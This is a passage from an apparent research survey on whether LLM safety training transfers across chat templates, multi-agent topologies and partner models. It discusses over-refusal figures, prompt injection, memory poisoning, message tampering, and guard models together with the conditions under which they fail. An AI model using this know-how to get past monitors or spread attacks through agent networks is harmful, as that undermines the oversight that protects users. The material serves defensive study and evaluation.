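The first term rewards the student for reproducing Dolly's answers, and the second for matching the teacher's probabilities. Both had equal weight (α = 0.5). One version of each student trained with the model's chat template, and the other trained on plain text without role tokens. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that each student answered harmfully in both formats.

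| Student | Distillation format | Tested with chat template | Tested with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| | Plain text | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| | Chat template | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| | Plain text | 14.3 | 34.8 |
| | Chat template | 19.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| | Plain text | 17.8 | 38.4 |
| | Chat template | 30.8 | 38.6 |

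Distillation with the chat template did the most damage when the test also used the chat template. The largest effect was on the SORRY-Bench benchmark, where Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 16.0% to 51.4%, compared with 19.2% after plain-text distillation. Budathoki and colleagues therefore suggest distilling with plain text and deploying with the chat template. An earlier study, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-Tuning*, similarly recommended leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it at deployment.

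The plain-text tests weaken this advice for anyone who can't control the scaffold. On HarmBench, plain-text distillation loses its advantage for Qwen and does worse for Gemma, though on SORRY-Bench it still leaves Gemma much safer (41.0% compared with 71.5%). Some of the damage apparently moves into the format that a standard test doesn't cover.

The researchers also gave the student and teacher different formats. When only one of them used the chat template, the rate of harmful answers stayed within about 2 points of the undistilled student's. Llama's HarmBench rate was 11.4% or 13.4% with mismatched formats, 29.8% when both used plain text, and 39.8% when both used the chat template. The researchers conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but these results suggest that the combination of formats matters at least as much.

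Another experiment removed parts of the chat template during testing. The table again shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer, here for the students before distillation. Boundary tokens mark where a sequence or turn begins and ends.

| Student | Complete template | No boundary tokens | No role tokens | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
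| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 32.1 |

For Gemma and Qwen, a template without role tokens was worse than no template. This matters in practice because a scaffold built for another model family is more likely to produce a partly wrong template than to omit the template. No single kind of token explained the damage from distillation across all three families. Without boundary tokens, the students distilled with the chat template were still 6 to 9 points less safe than the undistilled ones.

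### Training the dependence away

Training with varied formats is a natural remedy, and Budathoki and colleagues tried a simple version by mixing the two formats in the distillation data. With half of the examples in the chat template, the Llama and Gemma students kept about 90% of the extra answer quality that the chat template gives over plain text. For Gemma, the mixture also kept about 60% of the extra harmful answers on SORRY-Bench. For Llama, the mixture scored 23.1% on HarmBench, where lower is better, compared with 29.8% for plain text and 39.8% for the chat template. All the data was harmless, though, so the experiment did not test varied formats in refusal training.

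Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, argue that refusal training can teach a model shortcuts such as "refuse when the template looks like this" or "refuse when this word appears" instead of teaching it to judge what the user wants. In their reinforcement learning runs, the gap between safety with and without the template grew during the first 40 steps. The model then relied more on sensitive words and refused more harmless requests.

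Their method has one remedy for each shortcut. For the template, the model processes each training example twice. The second time, it can't attend to the template tokens, but it still has to produce the same safe answer y:

L = L_CE(y | X) + α L_CE(y | X_masked)

X is the complete input, and X_masked is the same input with the template hidden. In reinforcement learning, the second term applies only to answers that a judge rates as safe enough. To address sensitive words, the researchers find the words that most affect a refusal, then have GPT-4o write harmless requests that contain them. The model loses reward if it refuses these requests.

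The table shows results for the two remedies separately on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The first two numeric columns show the average percentage of harmful requests the model resisted across three test sets. The third shows the percentage of harmless requests it refused, and the last shows its average score on reasoning, knowledge and coding tests.

| Training | Resisted, with template | Resisted, without template | Harmless refused | Reasoning |
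|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 45.2 | 1.7 | 67.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 99.9 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| With template masking | 99.3 | 96.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| With harmless counterparts | 98.4 | 85.5 | 28.7 | 65.1 |
| With both (DeShortcut-Align) | 97.1 | 93.4 | 31.0 | 65.8 |

The full method narrows the gap between the two formats from 6.5 to 3.6 points. But on this model the gap narrows only because resistance with the template falls, while resistance without it stays at 93.4%. Template masking alone raises resistance without the template to 96.6%. The harmless counterparts lower it, but they also make unnecessary refusals much rarer.

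The full method did better on two other models trained with reinforcement learning. Resistance without the template rose from 87.9% to 91.3% on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 86.1% to 92.9% on Qwen3-4B, while resistance with the template fell by 4.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. With supervised fine-tuning instead, the method made both models less resistant in both formats, though they also refused fewer harmless requests.

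Removing a template is also a simpler change than moving a message from one role to another, and Liu, Sun and colleagues tested only removal. A model that ignored role tokens would handle the purchasing message badly, because it should treat "order 400 units today" as an instruction when it comes from a user and as information when it comes from a tool. It should still refuse a harmful request from either source. Training for unfamiliar scaffolds would therefore have to present the same partner message in all four positions and reward consistent refusals, while still teaching the model whose instructions to follow.

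## Moving trained agents between communication topologies

The scaffold determines how a message looks when it reaches an agent, while the communication topology determines who sent it, how many agents handled it on the way, and how often it comes back. A defender trained in a game like Self-RedTeam has encountered only the simplest topology, a single link to an attacker.

Researchers mostly test five larger shapes. In a *chain*, each agent passes its work to the next. In a *star*, one hub exchanges messages with all the other agents, which can't message each other. The manager and eight coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment formed a star. A *tree* is like a star whose outer agents have subordinates. In a *complete* network, every agent can message every other, and in a *random* one, each possible link exists with a fixed probability.

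### How one refusal rate gives different system results

Suppose five copies of a model work together and one of them receives a harmful message. Any agent that has the message sends it along each of its links with probability p. In a chain, star or tree, there is only one route between any two agents, so an agent d links from the start gets the message with probability pᵈ. The expected number of other agents reached is the sum over those agents:

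E = Σ pᵈ

With p = 0.3, a chain that starts at one end gives 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + 0.0081, or about 0.43. In a complete network, the message can arrive by several routes, so the formula doesn't apply, but the result is still exact. The last column shows the results if safety training lowers p to 0.1.

| Network of five agents | Others reached, p = 0.3 | Others reached, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, starting at one end | 0.43 | 0.11 |
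| Star, starting at an outer agent | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Star, starting at the hub | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Complete | 2.10 | 0.53 |

A test of a single agent would show the same drop, from 30% to 10%, in every row. But trained agents in a complete network still spread the message further than untrained agents in a chain. A message that starts at the hub of a star also reaches about twice as many agents as one that starts at the edge.

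### Why the rate itself can change

The calculation assumes that p stays the same wherever the agent sits. There are at least four reasons to doubt this.

The simplest effect of changing topology is repeated exposure. An agent that passes on a message 30% of the time has a 66% chance of passing it on at least once in three independent exposures. Real exposures aren't independent, and an agent could become more suspicious or more willing with each one. A complete network can also create an apparent majority, where an agent hears the same claim from three neighbors that all got it from one source and treats it as three opinions. The experiments below don't separate this effect from the effect of having more routes for a message to spread.

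Delegation can also remove the context that would have led an agent to refuse. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compares how two systems built around a coordinating agent handled the same harmful request. In Magentic-One, the coordinator noticed the harmful intent while planning but passed on only the instruction for the next step. The receiving agent had no reason to object and carried it out. In LangGraph, the coordinator missed the harm and passed on the whole request. The first agent refused, so the coordinator gave it to a second agent, which complied.

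An attack success rate would count these two failures as the same, though they need different fixes. Arora and colleagues therefore classify each run by which component objected and whether the objection stopped the task. They compared five architectures on four safety benchmarks and concluded that centralized systems are less robust when they hand out only single-step instructions, because such instructions hide the harmful goal.

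The fourth reason is the agent's role. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a chain and a hierarchy, each with four Qwen3-8B agents. In the chain, a solver answers, a verifier looks for errors, a corrector repairs them and a decider gives the final answer. In the hierarchy, three analyzers work separately and a synthesizer combines their answers. The researchers then replaced one agent at a time with an abliterated copy, which rarely refuses. The table shows the percentage of 159 HarmBench requests that received a harmful final answer.

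| Team | Abliterated agent | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | None | 17.6 |
| | Solver (first) | 42.8 |
| | Verifier | 19.5 |
| | Corrector | 20.8 |
| | Decider (last) | 18.9 |
| Hierarchy | None | 19.5 |
| | One analyzer | 22.6 to 27.0 |
| | Synthesizer (last) | 52.8 |

In the chain, the first agent matters most and the last hardly at all, while in the hierarchy the last agent matters most. So a developer can't learn from one topology which position to protect in another. The chain result may come from the prompts. The verifier's prompt limits it to finding errors, such as wrong units or faulty algebra, and a harmful answer can have none. Each row is a single run, so the small differences mean little, but the two large ones are hard to explain by chance.

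Whether a team of ordinary aligned agents is less safe than one agent depends on the test. On HarmBench, the single model gave harmful answers to 17.0% of requests and the chain to 17.6%, a difference of one request. StrongReject was scored by whether the system complied instead of whether its answer was harmful, and there the single model complied with 59.1% of requests and the chain with 81.8%. The teams evidently refused less, but there is little evidence from HarmBench that their answers were more harmful.

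### Undefended networks

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit *NetSafe* (2024) with first showing that the spread of misinformation and bias depends on the network's shape. They also compared network shapes directly, in runs without a defense. They instructed attackers among the agents to spread wrong answers to questions from CSQA, a commonsense quiz, and let the agents exchange messages for three rounds. The table shows the percentage of agents that ended up with a wrong answer.

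| Model | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9 | 45.3 | 48.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50.0 | 43.0 | 56.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2 | 63.4 | 74.4 | 76.3 |

Between 19% and 34% of the agents were already wrong before the first exchange, so the figures include ordinary mistakes. For DeepSeek and the two GPT models, the star and random networks are worse than the chain and tree. The random network's extra links may explain its result. The star has no more links than the chain or tree, but its hub puts every agent within two links of every other. For Claude, the random network is the best of the four, and for Llama the shape barely matters, so a ranking of topologies measured with one model may not hold for another.

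The ranking also depends on the attack. When Shi, Wang and colleagues attacked undefended GPT-4o-mini networks, poisoning the agents' memories succeeded 40.3% of the time in a chain and 60.6% in a star. Altering messages in transit succeeded more often in a chain (20.9%) than in a star (7.2%). An agent in a chain usually hears from only one other, which probably makes a forged message harder to notice.

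### Guards and trained agents

One way to defend such a network is to train a *guard*, a separate model that monitors the messages and intervenes when something looks wrong, while leaving the agents unchanged. The other is to train the agents themselves, as the co-training methods do. Most of the evidence on moving a defense between topologies concerns guards. It shows whether a detector still recognizes an attack in a new network, but not whether a trained agent still refuses there.

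G-Safeguard is a guard. It works in four steps after each round of messages:

1. It turns each agent's outputs into a vector, and does the same for the messages sent along each link.
2. A *graph neural network* updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that send it messages.
3. A classifier converts each updated vector into a probability that the agent is under attack.
4. The guard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so their messages don't reach anyone in the next round.

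The second step is

hᵢ′ = COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)})

where hᵢ is the vector of agent i, eᵢⱼ is the vector for its exchanges with agent j, and AGGR combines the results for all the agents j that send messages to i. The functions COMB, AGGR and ψ are the same for every agent, so nothing in the guard depends on how many agents there are or how they connect. This is why it can run on a network it has never seen.

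Wang and colleagues trained the guard on labeled attacks against GPT-4o-mini networks of five densities, from sparse to complete. To test whether the guard scales, they trained it on networks of eight agents and ran it on much larger ones. The table shows the percentage of agents the attack affected.

| Agents | No guard, round 1 | No guard, round 3 | Guard, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
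| 35 | 10.4 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| 65 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 11.5 |
| 80 | 5.3 | 22.8 | 2.2 |

The guard removed at least three quarters of the affected agents at every network size, which is good evidence that it transfers to larger networks. The 65-agent network did much worse than the 80-agent one both with and without the guard, so something other than size also affected the results.

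The guard transfers less reliably to new models. The next table covers tool attacks, where the attacker tries to get agents to misuse their tools. Each cell gives the attack success rate after three rounds, first without the guard and then with it.

| Model | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.5 → 3.0 | 47.5 → 4.2 | 40.2 → 3.6 | 26.2 → 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 → 5.4 | 12.5 → 1.7 | 6.7 → 0.8 | 3.3 → 4.2 |
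| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 → 60.8 | 70.8 → 58.3 | 70.7 → 49.1 | 65.0 → 53.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.8 → 29.2 | 25.9 → 29.3 | 16.7 → 25.0 | 17.5 → 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.7 → 42.7 | 47.4 → 50.9 | 67.9 → 25.0 | 50.0 → 26.7 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the model that produced the guard's training data, the guard worked in all four topologies. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks succeeded more often with the guard than without it in all four. For this kind of attack, changing the model reduced the guard's effectiveness far more than changing the topology.

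Llama's results are partly due to the 38% to 50% of its agents that had already given in before the first exchange, which a guard that acts only after agents have spoken can't undo. In the star, the guard held the rate at its starting level of 49.1%. High starting rates don't explain the increase for Claude, whose agents started at 4% to 7%. The guard may have cut links between honest agents, but Wang and colleagues don't investigate the increase. On memory attacks, the guard helped the Claude networks, reducing the attack success rate by about a quarter in every topology.

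### Guarding without labeled attacks

G-Safeguard needs examples of attacks to learn from, and real attackers rarely supply labeled ones. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a guard only on normal conversations between agents. It makes its own stand-ins for attackers by adding noise to the vectors of normal agents:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

Here x is the vector of an agent's response, ε is a random direction and α sets how far the fake attacker moves from the original. The guard describes each agent by its own response, the average response of its neighbors and the average over the whole network. It then learns to place normal agents close together and noisy ones far away. In use, it gives each agent a score:

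sᵢ = −(1/N) Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The function sim measures how similar two agents' learned vectors are, and N is the number of agents. The agent least like the others gets the highest score, and the guard cuts the links of the three highest-scoring agents.

The first three columns of numbers in the table show attack success on CSQA questions when G-Safeguard faced prompt injection, the type of attack it had trained on. In the last three, both guards had trained on prompt injection data but faced a memory attack. All agents run on GPT-4o-mini.

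| Topology | None | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | None | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Tree | 33.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 21.3 | 16.7 | 8.0 |
| Star | 50.3 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 27.0 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Random | 42.0 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

G-Safeguard does better than BlindGuard against the attack it was trained on, but the same or worse against the new one. The difference is clearer in their detection scores, measured by *AUC*, the probability that a guard ranks a randomly chosen attacker above a randomly chosen normal agent (50% is guessing). G-Safeguard's AUC against memory attacks was 94% to 96% when it was trained on them, but 60% to 64% when it was trained on prompt injection. BlindGuard's was 73% to 79%.

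BlindGuard's effectiveness also depends on the underlying model. With the weaker Qwen3-8B in a random network, prompt injection succeeded 75.3% of the time with no defense, 46.0% with BlindGuard and 21.0% with G-Safeguard. Miao and colleagues report that detection stayed about as accurate and attribute the higher rates to the weaker model's greater susceptibility to the remaining attackers.

The test setup favors BlindGuard because the guard flagged exactly three agents, and exactly three of the eight were hostile. When Miao and colleagues used a fixed score threshold instead, the results for prompt injection were similar, but memory attacks in the star topology succeeded 15.7% of the time, up from 9.3%. A guard that looks for outliers would also have trouble if most of the agents were hostile.

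### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard act after an agent has spoken, which is too late if it has already leaked a password. Cutting an agent's links also costs the team whatever useful work that agent was doing. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check each message before an agent receives it:

1. The guard attaches the message to its recipient in a model of the network.
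2. A graph neural network with two layers estimates how the message would affect the agents over about two rounds.
3. A second network, trained only on normal conversations, tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole system. Unfamiliar states produce larger errors.
4. If an error exceeds a threshold, the guard blocks a message from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, the guard asks the sender to write it again.

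The threshold comes from the errors on normal conversations:

τ = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The MAD is the median distance of those errors from their median. For example, if the median error is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the guard flags any error above about 0.19.

Shi and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on GPT-4o-mini networks with chain, tree, star and random topologies. Averaged over the attacks, the success rate in the four topologies was 33% to 36% without a defense and 15% to 19% with G-Safeguard. With SAIGuard, it was 5.1% in the chain, 5.2% in the tree, 4.6% in the star and 6.6% in the random network. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 64% without a defense to 80% with G-Safeguard and 90% with SAIGuard. They also report that attacks succeeded less often with SAIGuard than with the other guards on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in networks of up to 80 agents.

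Most of SAIGuard's lead over G-Safeguard comes from memory poisoning, where SAIGuard cut attack success to between 1.9% and 5.0% while G-Safeguard left it at 35% or more. Against prompt injection, G-Safeguard did better in the star and random networks. Part of SAIGuard's advantage comes from the test setup, which lets the guard replace the malicious input before the target agent acts on it. An agent with unsafe weights has no malicious input to replace, so the guard would have to catch its outgoing messages.

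Shi and colleagues don't report holding out any topology when training the guard, so their results show that it works in several topologies but not that it transfers to a new one. Their attack success rates also differ from those in earlier papers. Memory poisoning in an undefended GPT-4o-mini chain succeeded 18.1% of the time for Wang and colleagues, 22.3% for Miao and colleagues and 40.3% for Shi and colleagues, although all three built the attack from the same source. The papers don't all count success the same way, so a guard's figures are comparable only within one paper.

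### Agents trained inside a topology

*Train Locally, Learn Together* does train the agents. Each agent learns from its own part of the team's conversations, and the agents then reconcile their weights without a central trainer. The method is called ADMM, for *alternating direction method of multipliers*, and repeats three steps:

xᵢ ← argmin over x of fᵢ(x) + (ρ/2)‖x − (z − uᵢ)‖²

z ← average of (xᵢ + uᵢ)

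uᵢ ← uᵢ + xᵢ − z

Here xᵢ is agent i's copy of the trainable weights and fᵢ is its loss, which favors messages from conversations that ended safely. The copies are pulled toward a shared value z with strength ρ, and uᵢ is the running total of agent i's deviation from z. The training data also includes harmless questions, as Self-RedTeam's does.

Chen and colleagues trained and tested the chain and the hierarchy separately. The table shows attack success before and after ADMM training.

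| Team | HarmBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, all agents aligned | 17.6 → 10.7 | 81.8 → 50.2 |
| Chain, abliterated solver | 42.8 → 25.2 | 91.7 → 54.0 |
| Hierarchy, all agents aligned | 19.5 → 17.6 | 86.6 → 78.9 |
| Hierarchy, abliterated synthesizer | 52.8 → 26.4 | 88.2 → 44.1 |

Ordinary training with a central trainer did about as well, so the result isn't specific to ADMM, but coordination did matter. When each agent trained alone for its own role, the HarmBench rate in the chain with an abliterated solver fell only from 42.8% to 41.5%. The same ablation helped more in the hierarchy, where the rate fell from 52.8% to 34.6%.

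The method's benefit depends heavily on the topology. With aligned agents, it cut StrongReject failures by 32 points in the chain and 8 in the hierarchy. Chain length also seems to matter. With an abliterated solver, training lowered the HarmBench rate by 17.6 points in a chain of four agents and by 3.1 points in a chain of three. These are single comparisons, and Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion about size from them. Still, measuring the gain in one network would give a developer little basis for predicting the gain in another, even after retraining there.

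The experiment doesn't show what happens without retraining, because no agents moved from the chain to the hierarchy or back. It also updates the abliterated agent with the rest. This suits an operator who controls every agent and doesn't know which one is faulty, but that operator couldn't update a hostile partner run by somebody else. Testing that case requires a partner held out of training.

The missing experiment would be easy to add. All the agents in a team share one base model and are trained toward the same weights, so researchers could load the chain's weights into the hierarchy and the hierarchy's into the chain. They would need the untrained model in both teams as a baseline, and several runs of each setup. If the chain's weights lowered HarmBench failures in the hierarchy as much as the hierarchy's own weights did, the agents would have learned something that doesn't depend on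 their position; otherwise, they would have learned how to be safe in one particular team.

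## Testing safety with held-out partner models

Two trained teams would be enough to test transfer between topologies, by loading the weights of a team trained as a chain into a hierarchy. Testing transfer to new partners takes more teams, because a single unfamiliar partner may happen to be weak or strong, and one comparison can't separate that from good or bad transfer. A *cross-play matrix* addresses this by pairing every defender with every partner.

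### Building the matrix

The simplest design trains three copies of one base model as defenders, each against an attacker from a different family, and then tests every defender against every attacker. The numbers in this invented example are attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

| Defender trained against | Qwen attacker | Llama attacker | Gemma attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | 22 | 18 |
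| Llama | 30 | 8 | 25 |
| Gemma | 14 | 35 | 6 |

This is the joint-policy correlation matrix from game research, with failure rates in place of scores. The training pairs, on the diagonal, have an average failure rate of 6.3%. The other six cells average 24%, so the transfer gap is 17.7 percentage points. The worst cell, at 35%, is the Gemma-trained defender against the Llama attacker.

The mean failure rate, weighted by how often each partner appears, is the right figure when partners turn up for reasons unrelated to the defender's weaknesses, as most cooperative partners do. If 80% of the Gemma-trained defender's partners are Gemma models, 15% are Qwen and 5% are Llama, its expected failure rate is 0.8 × 6 + 0.15 × 14 + 0.05 × 35, or about 8.7%. The worst case matters when an attacker can choose the model, because the attacker will choose Llama and succeed 35% of the time. It also matters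 when a single failure does lasting harm, such as a leaked password.

The worst cell's rate is noisier than the mean. Suppose all six held-out cells had a true rate of 24% and each was measured with 100 attacks. The standard error of each cell would be √(0.24 × 0.76 / 100), or 4.3 points, and the highest measured rate of the six would average about 29%. A study should therefore rerun its worst cell with new attacks before reporting it.

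One training run per family isn't enough to tell whether a defender overfit to a model family or only to one opponent. Three seeds for each of the three families would give nine defenders and nine attackers, or 81 cells. Nine of these are training pairs, 18 pair a defender with an attacker from the same family but another run, and 54 cross families. If defenders fail about as often in the 18 as in the 54, changing the family adds little. Cells in the same row share a defender, so the confidence intervals should come from resampling whole training runs instead of individual attacks. If each run used as much compute as AdvGame's, nine runs would take up to about 6,900 GPU-hours.

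The table would be easier to interpret with a row for the untrained model. If that model fails 70% of the time against the Llama attacker and 36% against the Gemma attacker, then training halved the failure rate both for the Gemma-trained defender, which fails 35% of the time against Llama, and for the Qwen-trained defender, which fails 18% of the time against Gemma. It would also help to add a column for an attacker family that no defender trained against and no researcher used when choosing between methods. In the invented table, every family was used to train at least one defender, and anyone who used the table to pick a method has tuned to all three. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 held out attacks, datasets and a whole domain, but not an attacker family.

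The study also has to define the cells of its results matrix. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), each cell is a combination of dataset, attack family, protected model and defense, with 100 to 520 prompts. A transfer matrix would also need to fix the scaffold and the number of attempts per request, since changing either can shift the attack success rate more than changing the partner model does.

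### Melting Pot and its held-out bots

Researchers working on games built a test of this kind well before language-model agents were common. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines a test scenario as a *substrate*, meaning the map and the rules, plus a *background population* of bots. Agents can train in the substrate without limit, but they first meet the bots in the test. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots.

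Melting Pot varies the ratio of tested agents to bots as well as the partners. In *resident* mode the tested agents outnumber the bots, as when a company adds one outside agent to its own team. Chen and colleagues' team with one abliterated agent among three ordinary ones resembles this mode. In *visitor* mode the bots outnumber the tested agents, as when a company sends its assistant into somebody else's network. A third mode fills every slot with copies of one agent, which exposes agents that do well only because their training partners did part of the job.

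The results show that a good training score can hide a weakness. Some agents trained on the group's shared reward instead of their own. In two of the games, they scored about as well as the selfish versions with their training partners, but with the bots they scored much closer to random play. They had trained only with cooperators, so bots that didn't cooperate could exploit them.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite from about 85 scenarios to more than 250, across more than 50 substrates, with three training runs per substrate for each baseline. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and tested its agents on four of the games but left out the test scenarios, and with them the held-out partners, because it studied cooperation rather than generalization. Several Melting Pot researchers have since moved to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities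 of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025).

### A matrix of attack methods

For language-model safety, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, come closest to a full matrix. Their attacker is a *generative flow network*. To avoid narrowing to a few tactics, it learns to write each attack y with a probability proportional to its reward, π(y) = R(y)/Z. Z is the total reward of all possible attacks, which nobody can calculate for text, so the method compares attacks in pairs and Z cancels out:

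L = [ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂)) ]²

In the cross-attack test, the researchers collected attacks from each of four methods, fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse each collection, and ran all four methods against all four copies. GFN is an earlier generative flow network, Jailbreak-R1 is a published attacker that they used without retraining, and Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of topics and styles. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent over 1,024 attacks, averaged over three trials.

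| Defender trained on attacks from | GFN | Jailbreak-R1 | Rainbow Teaming | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 93.8 | 7.4 | 66.1 | 92.6 |
| GFN | 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 19.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 56.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 64.1 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 83.2 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The failure rate averages 1.9% across the four cells where the defender faces the method it trained on, and 21.3% across the other twelve. No defender's own average on unfamiliar methods is close to 21.3%. The Rainbow Teaming defender fails 50.7% of the time on average against methods it didn't train on, and the Stable-GFlowNet defender fails 0.3% of the time.

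The choice of test attackers (the columns) matters just as much. Jailbreak-R1 rarely beat even the original model, so low success rates in its column are weak evidence that a defender is safe. An attacker trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded 91.7% of the time against the original model but used only about three distinct attacks, and it almost never succeeded against any of the fine-tuned copies. If it had been the only test attacker, all four defenders would have looked almost perfectly safe.

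This experiment also bears on whether training on more varied attacks makes a defender safer. The GFN and Stable-GFlowNet attackers were about equally successful against the original model, but GFN's successes fell into about 18 distinct groups and Stable-GFlowNet's into 134. When each defender faced the other method's attacks, the one trained on Stable-GFlowNet's did far better. Against the two methods that neither defender had trained on, it led by only 2.4 and 0.1 points. There wasn't much room for a larger lead, since Jailbreak-R1 was weak from the start and both defenders stopped nearly all of Rainbow Teaming's attacks.

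The matrix tests new attack methods but not new model families. Every defender is a small Qwen model, and two of the four attackers started from a Qwen model of the same size. The figures cover attack success and variety but not benign compliance. The protocol also does not retrain an attacker against the fine-tuned model.

### An open arena for attackers and defenders

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform where anyone's attacker can be tested against anyone's defense, as long as both can answer simple web requests. The two sides compete over a shared target model that holds made-up secrets. A judge can check a suspected leak against the list of secrets, so an account number that isn't on the list doesn't count as a leak.

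When the defense blocks an attack, the platform still generates the target's reply, scores it and withholds it. This makes it possible to distinguish strong attacks that the defense stopped from weak ones that would have failed anyway. The platform also records whether the defense or the target itself prevented the harm. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defense got a perfect defense rate without blocking anything, because the target declined every request.

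The target model mattered most. With the same attacker and the weakest defense, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% when the target was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% when it was Ministral-3B. A defender's score can therefore depend heavily on which target model is used in the test.

Repeated runs also varied a lot. The weakest defense, tested three times against GPT-4o, gave an ASR of 20%, 0% and 20%. If each round independently had a 13.3% chance of success, the average of the three runs, a 30-round run with no successes would happen about once in 73 tries. The attacker adjusts to the results of earlier rounds, so rounds within a run probably aren't independent, and 30 rounds provide less evidence than 30 separate tests.

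Apart from the GPT-4o tests, nearly all the results are single runs, and they cover one attacker and four defenses. The platform didn't record which models served as targets, so Shen and colleagues inferred them from request logs, with weaker evidence for Gemini than for GPT-4o and Ministral. The defenses are filters around a model, not models that learned from an opponent, so the results show how to score a matrix but provide no evidence about whether training transfers.

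### Conversations between agents

CONVERSE, in which an assistant negotiates with an outside company's agent, is a more realistic test of how assistants handle a partner that is only partly hostile. It has 611 attacks on private data and 253 that aim at unauthorized actions or unwanted purchases, across 12 invented users. Gomaa and colleagues tested seven assistants against the same kind of outside agent, so the results compare assistants well but can't show how any of them would do with a different partner.

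Results vary by task. Claude Sonnet 4.0 leaked private data in 55.8% of attacks on travel planning and in 72.9% across travel, real estate and insurance combined. Its failure rate on unauthorized actions was 4.4% on travel and 10.7% across all three, so a travel-only test would have made it look safer than it was.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were both tested and also used to run the study. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the scenarios and attacks, which the researchers checked manually, and GPT-5 judged the outcomes. On the travel tasks, both Claude assistants took unauthorized actions under attack less than 5% of the time, while the other five did so more than 17% of the time. Claude models may be more careful about actions, or they may recognize attacks that a Claude model wrote. The privacy results don't support the second explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4 leaked more than three of the other assistants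 did. GPT-5 did worst on both kinds of attack, so there is no obvious sign that it favored itself as judge. Repeating the test with attacks written by another model family would show whether the Claude assistants' lower rates depend on who wrote the attacks.

### What else can produce a gap, or hide one

Model families with different names can still be related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it would be a poor held-out partner for a defender that trained against Qwen. Models can also be linked less visibly through their training data. Gemini wrote some of the starting material for the attackers in AgentSafeEvo and MAGIC, so a Gemini attacker would be partly familiar to both defenders, although neither played against one. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to rule out such links, so a study can at best list the known ones.

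A held-out partner can also be stronger than the training partner, and a more capable model is usually more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) removes this difference by using the same model as both the persistent adversarial user and the assistant for up to 101 turns, but the partner is then no longer unfamiliar. Adding a row to the matrix for a model without the safety training keeps the partner unfamiliar and corrects for its strength on average.

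Attackers can also differ in how much compute they use. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the compute an attack needs to reach a given level of risk. The GCG attack needed about 20 times as much compute against Qwen2.5-7B as against the 0.5B version, while the JailBroken attack needed less than three times as much. Attacks succeeded at similar rates against two safety-trained versions of a model, but one version took noticeably more compute to break. Comparing results at a single compute level would miss such differences.

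Judges can shrink or widen the gap. If a judge catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true failure rate p appears as:

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

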